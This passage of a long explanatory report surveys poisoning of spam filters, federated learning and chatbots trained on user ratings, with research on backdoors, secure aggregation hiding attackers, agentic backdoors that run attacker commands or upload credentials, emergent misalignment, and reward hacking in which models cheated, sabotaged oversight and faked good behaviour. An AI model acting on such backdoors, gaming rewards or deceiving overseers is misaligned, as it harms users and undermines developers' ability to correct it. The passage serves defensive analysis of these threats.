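A lack of reports would be reassuring only if attacks usually became public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an attacker has tried to poison a major chatbot's feedback, and a 20% chance that such an attempt would come to light. After hearing of no attempt, they should lower their estimate only to

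(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

The chance of discovery may well be low. Only the developer can see the ratings, and it may delete suspicious ones as ordinary spam without investigating their purpose. If it recognises an attack, publishing the details could embarrass it and help the next attacker. Outsiders see only the model's answers, and a model may favour a product without having been manipulated. Even OpenAI, which had all the data, took months to work out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

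Attackers may also need time. The first published evidence of spammers casting false votes on a large scale came about seven years after researchers corrupted a spam filter in the laboratory. Language models that update within hours are much newer than spam filters were then.

The absence of reports is evidence against conspicuous attacks. If strangers had used ratings to make a major chatbot behave as strangely for everyone as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update, people would probably have noticed, even if they had blamed the developer. They could take much longer to notice a small preference for one brand of boots.

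## How much of the training data must an attacker control?

Popularity protects a chatbot only if an attacker needs a certain share of the training data, rather than a certain number of examples. If the attacker needs 1%, for instance, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is safe from anyone who can't afford a vast number of accounts, such as a boot maker who votes from 50 fake ones. But if the attacker needs only a certain number of examples, 250 false ratings do as much harm among 25 million honest ones as among 25,000.

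Federated learning, in which users' devices compute model updates and a server combines them, is the closest link between spam filters and language models on this question. Like a spam filter, a model trained this way learns from many strangers. Google has used the method to train the next-word predictor in Gboard, its phone keyboard.

### One round of federated averaging

The server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed and sends back an update, which is a list of changes to the weights. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

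new weights = old weights + (1/m) · Σ (phone's weights − old weights).

The sum runs over the m phones in the round. The server then sends the new model to another group of phones and repeats the process.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single participant can control this average. Suppose 100 phones count equally, and an attacker wants to raise one of the model's weights from 0.50 to 0.70. If the attacker's phone sends a change of 0.20, the server divides it by 100 and the weight rises only to 0.502. If the phone sends a change of 20, the weight rises to 0.70. The attacker can scale up the changes to all the weights in the same way to replace the shared model with their own. Late in training, the honest updates mostly cancel each other out and barely change the result.

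The researchers tried this on a small model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts, with about 80,000 simulated participants. The backdoor made the model complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single scaled-up update planted a backdoor that at first worked almost every time. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who controlled 8 participants achieved an average success rate of 50%. An attacker who could only corrupt the training text, and not scale up the update, needed far more participants. The number is 400 in the paper's introduction but 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in its results section.

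### Capping the size of an update

A server can take away the power to replace the model by limiting the size of each update. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. If it exceeds a cap, M, the server shrinks the whole update to fit:

capped update = update / max(1, size/M).

If the model in the example had only one weight, a cap of 0.5 would shrink the attacker's change from 20 to 0.5, which would move the average by 0.005. The attacker would need 40 rounds to raise the weight by 0.20, and updates from honest phones might lower it in the meantime.

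*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested caps on the size of each participant's update to a model that reads handwritten digits, using samples from 3,383 people. The attacker controlled one of the 30 participants in every round and wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. A cap of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected accuracy on the main task. A cap of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little random noise to the updates made it more effective. The attacks became weaker as the attackers' share of participants fell below 1%.

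A chatbot developer who collects ratings on its own servers already has this kind of cap, because nobody can make one click count as 100. An attacker there is in the same position as the one who needed hundreds of participants instead of eight.

### How secure aggregation hides an attacker

An update can reveal what a phone's owner has typed, so some federated systems use secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server. In a simple version, two phones share a secret random number, say 7. One adds 7 to its update and the other subtracts 7. The server can't work out either update from the numbers it receives, but their sum is correct because the 7s cancel out. When every pair of phones does this, the server can work out only the total.

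The same secrecy protects an attacker. The server can't pick out a poisoned update that it can't see, and if the new model malfunctions, the server can't identify the phone responsible. It can't cap the updates either, so the phones must do that themselves before they add the random numbers, and a hacked phone can skip this step. Sun and colleagues pointed to cryptographic proofs that would let a phone show that its update was within the cap without revealing the update. In 2019 researchers were still trying to make such proofs efficient enough to use.

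Bagdasaryan and colleagues doubted that inspecting the updates would help much anyway. Updates from honest users vary widely because people write about different things, and an attacker can train a poisoned model to resemble an ordinary one.

### Attacks on rare inputs

Honest participants can correct a backdoor only if their data contains inputs similar to those it affects. In the Reddit experiment, the model forgot backdoors in common phrases sooner than backdoors in unusual ones, probably because other people's posts also contained the common phrases and training on those posts overwrote the backdoors.

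*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks built around inputs that almost no honest participant has. One taught a model to label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Another made a next-word predictor complete sentences about Athens with unflattering words. The attackers needed to control between 0.5% and 1% of participants. To get past the server's cap on update size, they kept their update within it throughout their own training, so the server did not shrink it.

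The attacks also worked against Krum and Multi-Krum, two methods that ignore updates far from the rest. Both methods tend to exclude honest people whose data is unusual, so a model trained this way may work worse for minorities even if no one attacks it.

### How many phones an attacker could realistically control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, replied that researchers had given their hypothetical attackers impossible resources. Some studies assumed an attacker controlled 25% of participants. On Gboard, which had about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues thought the realistic upper limit was 0.1% for an attacker who only corrupts the data on phones, and 0.01% for one who hacks the phones to alter the updates they send.

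Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones. The researchers estimate a price of about $25 each, so buying them would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need skilled engineers to keep the malicious software working, and those engineers could use their access for bank fraud or ransomware instead.

In one handwriting test without any defence, corrupting the data of 0.1% of participants lowered the model's accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, and altering the updates sent by 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%. With existing defences, even attackers who controlled 1% of participants usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. A simple cap on update size protected the model as well as much more complicated methods did.

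These results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because the two groups studied different attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attempts to make a model worse at everything, which honest participants can counteract with data on every subject. They also assumed that the company had already dealt with fake accounts. A chatbot developer can't assume this, because a verified account can cost as little as 10 cents, compared with about $25 for a phone.

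### Federated tuning of large models

Training a model with billions of weights is too much work for most participants, so in newer experiments they usually leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a much smaller set of added weights. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes a system in which the participants and the server exchange only the adapters. For the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an adapter can have about 17 million weights, or 0.25% of the total.

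These experiments often simulate only ten participants, which is closer to a group of hospitals sharing a model than to a billion phone users. *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticized research on backdoors for relying on strong assumptions about the attacker and covering a narrow range of conditions.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies participants who were all honest, some of whom had unknowingly collected poisoned data from public sources. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one participant in ten had such data, and more than 60% of the time when four in ten did. The experiment can't show whether this increase came from the larger share of data that was poisoned or the larger number of poisoned examples, because going from one affected participant to four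 presumably quadrupled the number as well.

Krum and another older defence, FreqFed, kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the participants had poisoned data. Both failed once most participants had it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, found that FreqFed did much worse, even though at most four participants in ten were malicious. One of their backdoors made Llama 2 produce negative text 92% of the time with no defence and 94% of the time with FreqFed. The attackers in this experiment enlarged their updates by a fifth and used different backdoors, which may explain the difference in results.

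Chen and colleagues proposed looking for participants whose updates are too similar. Attackers with a common goal push the weights the same way, while honest participants' updates vary because their data differs. The server scores the similarity of each pair of updates, with a maximum of 1, and links pairs that score above 0.8. It then ignores participants whose pattern of links is unlike the majority's. This reduced the success rate of the backdoor described above to zero. The method detected attackers with an average accuracy of 95.5% and wrongly excluded about 2% of honest participants, but a few attacks still worked 15% to 21% of the time.

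The webmail provider that in 2011 looked for accounts that voted alike used much the same idea. A chatbot developer could use it too, since it can see every rating. The method wouldn't work for a keyboard company that uses secure aggregation, because the server has to compare individual updates and secure aggregation hides them.

### The 250-document experiment

In federated averaging, every additional honest participant in a round reduces the attacker's influence, because the server averages the participants' updates. Ordinary training instead adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Adding honest data adds more batches, but it doesn't shrink the adjustments that the poisoned examples cause. The honest data has to undo those adjustments, and it may contain no examples that do.

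In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of this kind up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They designed the poisoned documents to make each model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

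The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 of these documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so increasing the clean text more than twentyfold gave no real protection.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well the backdoor worked. They got a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

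### Why a large honest majority may not help

The SpamBayes formula shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, the word "turbine" appeared in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 2 of 5,000 spam emails, and 101 attack emails raised its spam score from 0.09 to 0.83. Suppose the inbox is ten times larger but none of the extra emails mentions turbines. The attack emails now make up only 0.1% of the training set, yet the score still rises to

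(50,000 × 103) / (50,000 × 103 + 50,101 × 20) ≈ 0.84.

If the extra emails mention turbines as often as the original ones did, the word appears in 200 legitimate emails and 20 spam emails before the attack. The same 101 attack emails then raise the word's score only to 0.38. Unpoisoned data gives the filter almost no protection unless it concerns the same subject as the attack.

A language model is far more complicated than a table of word scores, but a trigger phrase that no honest person writes is an extreme case of a rare word. Adding more clean text doesn't add examples of the phrase, so no clean example directly teaches the model to respond to it normally.

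Extra clean data can even help an attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained two small language models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received one that had gone out of use since 1838. When Michael then asked about other subjects, the models replied like someone from the 19th century at most 10% of the time. They repeated the training with 20,000 more examples, in which users with other names asked the same questions and received current names. The rate rose to 72% and 77% in the two models, but stayed low for users who weren't called Michael.

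Clarke and colleagues suggest that the first models' training data did not show whether the old-fashioned answers went with the name Michael or with questions about birds, and that the clean examples ruled out the questions. Clean data on unrelated subjects did not have this effect. The attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. When the researchers used 100 instead of 600 and kept the total number of examples the same, the rate for one of the models was below 8%.

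### What the experiment left open, and what later work found

The 250-document experiment taught models to write gibberish, which is a very simple behaviour to learn. It didn't test whether harder behaviours need more examples, or whether a backdoor from a model's initial training would survive the later training that turns it into an assistant. It also didn't test user ratings. The attacker chose every token of the poisoned documents, which averaged about 1,680 tokens each, whereas someone who rates a chatbot's reply can only make the model's own words more or less likely.

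Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed the first two questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor that made an agent download and run an attacker's program, then gave the model a full course of clean training. The backdoor survived, but it needed many more poisoned documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, a model with 4 billion weights ran the attacker's command in response to 1.4% of test requests. With about 500,000 documents, it did so for 20%. Both figures are higher than the rate for a single attempt would be, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as a success if the agent ran the command even once.

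The type of trigger mattered a lot. When Hu and colleagues used file paths containing the word "anthropic" instead of the rare string, the largest amount of poison worked on about 93% of requests. They gave every model the same amount of training text, so their results don't show whether the attack depended on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data in 161 fine-tuning runs. The backdoor made an agent upload the user's passwords and other credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never planted it reliably, even when they made up nearly half the data. With about 1,000 or more, it often took hold, and the share made no consistent difference. However, the number of clean examples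 ranged only from 795 to 3,181, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by thousands to one.

Clean data again made the attack harder to detect. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors almost never uploaded credentials on dates that should not have triggered them. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27, and the rest often uploaded credentials on the wrong dates.

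Other experiments have produced very different thresholds. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples were enough to give a backdoor in a small adapter a success rate above 90%. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no steady relationship with model size. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion weights but failed completely in those with 7 and 70 billion. The number 250 is therefore specific to one simple attack. More generally, adding clean data often does not raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs.

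### The arithmetic of fake accounts

Suppose 250 false ratings are enough to make a chatbot recommend a certain hiking boot, and the developer accepts at most five ratings per account. The attacker then needs 250/5 = 50 accounts, however many honest users there are. If the attacker instead needs 1% of all ratings, and every honest user also submits five, the attacker needs one account for every 99 honest users.

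| Honest raters | Accounts needed if 250 ratings are enough | Accounts needed if the attacker must supply 1% of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | about 100 |
| 1 million | 50 | about 10,000 |
| 100 million | 50 | about 1 million |

At 10 cents per verified account, attacking the largest service costs $5 if success depends only on the number of ratings the attacker supplies, and about $100,000 if it depends on their share of the training data. The exact number matters less. If the attacker needed 1,000 ratings, close to the number of examples that often worked for Pallakonda and colleagues, 200 accounts would be enough and would cost $20. Even 25,000 ratings would require only 5,000 accounts, which would cost $500.

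The number of honest users matters again if the developer trains on a random sample of the ratings. If it receives 500 million ratings and trains on 5 million, only two or three of the attacker's 250 are likely to be included. To get 250 into the sample, the attacker would have to submit about 25,000 ratings from 5,000 accounts. If the service doubled in size and the developer still trained on 5 million ratings, the attacker would need 10,000 accounts. This protection is weaker if the developer picks extra ratings on rare subjects to make the training data more varied.

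Nobody appears to have measured whether an attack through ratings on a large commercial model depends on the number of malicious ratings or on their share of all ratings. The closest evidence is Hillel and colleagues' experiment with false financial news, in which adding many more ordinary ratings weakened the attack only modestly.

How much of the data an attacker must control probably depends on what they want to change. Someone who wants a chatbot to be rude to everyone has to outweigh honest ratings on every subject, but the boot maker has to outweigh only the ratings of answers about hiking boots. If 40 honest users rate five of those answers each, they supply 200 ratings. The attacker's 50 accounts can outvote them by also rating five each, even if 100 million other people are rating answers about recipes and spreadsheets.

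## Does a poisoned update stay narrow or spread?

False ratings of answers about hiking boots might also change what a chatbot says on other subjects. If the damage is limited to boots, the developer has one bad recommendation to find and correct. But if it spreads, a few false ratings could make the model worse at things the attacker never thought about.

### What a poisoned email changes in a spam filter

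A filter that adds up word weights keeps most of the damage close to the words in the poisoned email. Take the filter from the earlier example, which had weights for "pills", "unsubscribe" and "meeting". When it learns from a labelled email, it changes each weight by

change = step size × (label − predicted probability) × x.

The label is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and x is 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. A spammer clicks "Not Spam" on an email that contains "pills" and "unsubscribe" but not "meeting". The filter had given that email a 73% probability of spam, so with a step size of 0.1, the weight of each word present changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.73) = −0.073.

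| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −2 | −2.073 |
| "pills" | 2.5 | 2.427 |
| "unsubscribe" | 0.5 | 0.427 |
| "meeting" | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A poisoned update also shifts the starting score, which counts in every email, but honest examples on all subjects push it back. SpamBayes behaves similarly. The dictionary attack damaged it broadly only because the attacker put tens of thousands of words in each email. However far the damage spreads, a filter can only mislabel messages.

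Filters built on neural networks fall between word filters and language models. Like word filters, they produce only a label or a score, but different kinds of email share the same weights. When Kaspersky poisoned its own network against one company's headers, the larger dose of poisoned data also made the network quarantine more of other companies' emails that had similar Message-Ids.

### Why a language model can spread a lesson

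In preference tuning, a rating changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the rated reply's log probability. The effect on some other reply is therefore roughly

step size × reward × Σ (slope for the rated reply × slope for the other reply),

where the sum runs over all the weights. In a word filter, two emails with no words in common share only the starting score, so the equivalent sum is small. In a language model, almost every weight affects both replies. The products can be positive or negative and often cancel out, which is why most training on cookery doesn't ruin a model's algebra. They add up when the model uses the same weights for something the two replies have in common.

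In a toy model of this effect, a careless answer to a coding question has the score c + s, and a careless answer to a medical question has the score m + s, where s is a shared tendency to be careless. Both scores start at −4, which the filter's formula converts into a probability of 1.8%. Training that rewards careless code raises c and s by 1 each. The probability of careless code then rises to 12%, and the probability of careless medical advice rises to 4.7%, although no training example mentioned medicine. ChatGPT's goblins spread in a similar way, from replies in the "Nerdy" personality to replies without it.

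Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how far the effect of learning a single text can spread. They prepared 1,320 short texts, many of them strange, and trained models on one at a time, mixed with ordinary examples. After learning a text that linked joy to the colour vermilion, a model also began to describe polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The effect was much weaker in sentences on unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs. Showing a model a text three times was enough to produce the effect, even with 20 batches of training between showings.

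Surprising texts spread the most. If the model had given a text's key word less than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming next, learning the text also changed the model's output on related sentences. Above that threshold there was little spread. False ratings may spread less than planted texts, because ratings work best on statements the model already makes about half the time. This is a guess, since Sun and colleagues did not test ratings.

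### Training on insecure code

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026; first reported in February 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. As they expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The tuned model advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman, and said in another answer that AI should enslave humans.

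Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. Another language model graded the answers for harm and removed incoherent ones, so the 20% does not include gibberish.

Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lies in the assistant's apparent intent, because slipping a security hole into a stranger's program seems malicious in a way that supplying a requested example does not. Feedback on a coding assistant is closer to the malicious case, because users who accept a flawed suggestion usually haven't asked for the flaw.

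The researchers also compared their insecure-code model with others that had learned to comply with harmful requests. Those others did not become broadly malicious. The insecure-code model usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only for refusals could miss the problem.

### Personas as an explanation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside OpenAI's models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break one layer's numbers down into 2.1 million features, of which only a few are active at any moment. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training the model on bad data, then turned these features up or down to see whether the model's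 behaviour changed.

The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the models trained on bad data. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code more likely, so training on insecure code strengthens that character, which also gives bad medical advice. The character corresponds to the shared tendency s in the toy model.

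Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination. The explanation is still disputed, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it an open question why such narrow data has such broad effects.

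Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with rewards alone. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice. This is closer to learning from ratings than the insecure-code experiment, because the model wrote its own replies and received only a number for each. But the grader rewarded bad replies more consistently than real users would.

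### Reward hacking

A developer can also reward bad behaviour by accident. In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended, as Composer did when it issued broken tool calls to avoid a penalty. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model had learned to cheat on real coding tasks from the company's own training. The model went on to commit sabotage and fake good behaviour, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) notes. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training on chats then removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

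Other experiments have found less spread. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, and it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it still scored 0% on their main test of broad misalignment. When researchers trained open models on tasks where the models could cheat, they saw plenty of cheating, but broad misbehaviour appeared only sometimes or not at all. Learned cheating can therefore spread to other behaviour, but nobody can yet predict when it will.

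### Reward models

A reward model trained on users' ratings judges replies on every subject, so a fault that spread through it could affect all later training. Puri and Prakash tested this on two open reward models with 8 billion weights. They trained the models on 1,000 pairs of replies about either medicine or personal finance, labelling the harmful reply in each pair as the better one. Before this training, the models never preferred the harmful reply in test pairs from eight fields, including law, sport and home safety. The Llama-based model preferred it in 88% of test pairs after the medical training and in more than 95% after the financial training.

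The damage would have been easy to overlook, because the altered Llama model lost only about five points on RewardBench 2, a standard test, and still scored higher than the other reward model had before any tampering. A control model trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical replies chose the harmful reply in less than 10% of the test pairs.

Language models trained on the same pairs changed less. With DPO, Llama's preference for harmful replies rose from 25% to between 67% and 71%, and Qwen's rose only from about 23% to 31%. None of the 800 open answers the researchers collected after DPO was misaligned, so here too the training changed how the models ranked replies more than what they wrote. The reward models' preference for harmful replies also weakened on questions further from the training topic. On the open questions from Betley and colleagues, the Llama reward model preferred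 the harmful reply in 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training.

Every pair in this experiment had the wrong label. A real developer's data would also include honest medical ratings, which would directly contradict the false ones.

### Conditions that limit the spread

Some models are more susceptible than others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. The effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights, and it generally grew with size. Betley and colleagues also found almost no effect in weaker models, while GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about half the time. These results are little reassurance for a company that updates a model as large as Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights.

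Gentler training helps keep the damage narrow. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually mastered the narrow task before they misbehaved elsewhere, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the skill. In commercial models whose training researchers could not stop partway, a smaller step size removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about stopping early, because the Qwen model they followed kept improving at the narrow task after its other answers had started to get worse. A developer who doesn't know that the feedback is poisoned can't use progress on the narrow task to decide when to stop, but could still keep the steps small and the training short.

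Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it also depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Differences in response length explained most of an apparent quick recovery. Harmless but odd training can produce a small effect too. *Position* (2026) reports that 54 of 918 coherent replies (5.9%) from a model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences were misaligned. A rate of a few per cent after training on bad data is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned malice. The 20% and 50% rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are harder to dismiss.

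Developers can also alter the update itself. When Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes, PaLM 2, an older Google model, still learned the new text, but the typical spread to related sentences fell by 96%. Rewriting the text to lead more gradually up to the surprising word reduced the spread by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about half in two other models. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) describes blending the badly trained adapter with an unrelated harmless one. The broad misbehaviour faded before the narrow behaviour the model had been trained on.

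These methods would protect the rest of the model better than they would protect the attacker's target. An update could still carry the boot maker's recommendation even if it no longer affected anything else.

### When bad examples are a small part of the data

Many of these experiments trained models on only bad examples, whereas most of the ratings in a feedback update are honest. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a set of 6,000. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data. By this measure, an attacker who supplied 1% of a chatbot's ratings would fall far short of making it broadly malicious.

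Dubiński and colleagues found that the good examples can hide the misbehaviour instead of preventing it. They trained models on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the usual questions, which had nothing to do with code. They asked the questions first normally and then with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, asked normally | Misaligned answers, asked for a Python string |
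|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained under the Python instruction even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture. In another test, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then answered the usual questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

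Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples in two ways, by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse in contexts that resemble those examples. Good data counteracts the general change but may not correct the change in those contexts. Similarly, in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with old bird names, clean examples taught the models to give old-fashioned answers only to a user called Michael.

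Bad examples can look harmless individually. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset from an earlier study led by Betley. The dataset combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. A reviewer could have approved each of the 90 answers, which made up about 3% of the data and all used a distinctive format. When a prompt asked for that format, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally.

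A small share of training can also spread good behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two OpenAI models by reinforcement learning, using the same data for 95% of the computation. For the remaining 5%, one model received health conversations with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating in code. In a related experiment, the behaviour of a model trained on such traits in many fields also deteriorated less when the researchers later trained it to give unsafe medical answers. The 5% experiment is the closest of these experiments to a real update, and it suggests that 5% of the training can change a model's general character if the rewards are consistent.

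Poisoning 5% of the ratings would be expensive for an attacker but possible. In a training set of 5 million, that means 250,000 ratings, or five from each of 50,000 accounts. Honest users are more likely to produce that many bad ratings. If programmers accept flawed suggestions because the code runs, insecure code could easily make up several per cent of a coding assistant's rewarded replies. No one seems to have published an experiment testing whether such ratings, mixed into a large commercial update, cause broad misbehaviour.

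### Explaining the bad examples during training

The control with the security class suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a request for wrong answers as part of a game. Training is then less likely to make the model malicious in general. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's study found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and the company began using the method to train Claude.

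An instruction used in training can become a trigger for misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code meant for teaching behaved well on the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 models that were given the training instruction again produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training replies, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding the reasoning behind each answer to the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

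Learning from ratings has one of these advantages, since the model trains on its own replies. But a developer can write a suitable explanation only for bad behaviour it can anticipate, such as cheating on programming tests. It could not anticipate a stranger's plan to promote boots.

### Whether broad damage is easier to notice

Broad misbehaviour would be a nuisance to most attackers. If a boot maker poisoned a chatbot to promote its boots and the chatbot also started suggesting that users hire a hitman, users would complain and the developer might discard the whole update. A narrow backdoor gives nobody a reason to complain until someone uses the trigger. Poisoned updates might be easier to catch if their effects tended to spread to other behaviour.

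This argument works well for misbehaviour that appears everywhere. If 20% of a model's answers are harmful, a tester who reads 20 answers has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. The argument is weaker when the misbehaviour depends on context. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 trained on bad medical advice that came with a trigger. The model gave misaligned answers at most 0.5% of the time without the trigger and about 20% of the time with it, whatever share of the training data was harmless. Damage can therefore affect many subjects and still be as hidden as a backdoor.

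Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does before a release, would cover more contexts than a fixed list of chat questions. For a coding assistant, the replayed sessions would contain plenty of code, which is the cue that triggered misbehaviour in Dubiński and colleagues' models. But few people ask a coding assistant for advice about their marriage, so the worst answers might still not appear.

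A developer can also look inside the model. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers on the ordinary test. The feature could therefore give early warning of malice. But it probably wouldn't change if the model learned to prefer one company's boots, because that preference involves no malice.

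## Can a poisoned update be undone?

Suppose a developer discovers that false ratings have taught its chatbot to recommend one maker's hiking boots. Closing the attacker's accounts prevents further ratings from them, but the chatbot still recommends the boots. A spam filter that has learned from false reports can be much easier to repair.

### Deleting an email from a word-count filter

SpamBayes stores only counts, so its operator can undo a poisoned email exactly. In the earlier example, 101 attack emails raised the spam score of "turbine" from 0.09 to 0.83. Subtracting 101 from both the number of spam emails and the number of spam emails containing "turbine" brings the score back to 0.09. The filter is then the same as if the attack emails had never arrived, even if it has learned from other mail since.

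To undo the update, the operator needs copies of the attack emails, or at least lists of their words. Without these, new mail will still gradually dilute the attack. If the filter learns from another 50,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails that mention turbines at the old rate, the score falls to 0.36. A filter that discards everything older than three months eventually loses the poison completely.

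Subtraction doesn't always work, even for filters. Some, like the one in Graham-Cumming's experiment, train on their own classifications. If a poisoned filter marks real emails about turbines as spam and then learns from them, those wrong labels remain after the operator deletes the attack emails. In a filter that uses logistic regression, the size of each change depends on the weights at the time, so a poisoned email also affects every later change, and there is no fixed amount to subtract. But engineers can retrain such a filter from the beginning with far less computation than a language model would need.

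### Three remedies for a language model

Researchers call this problem machine unlearning, a term from a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. As *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains, the ideal result is a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. A language model developer has three main ways to approach it.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
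| Rollback to an earlier checkpoint | The date of the first bad update | Later improvements | The developer trains on the poisoned logs again |
| Retraining without the bad data | A list of the bad examples | A new training run | Some bad examples remain in the data |
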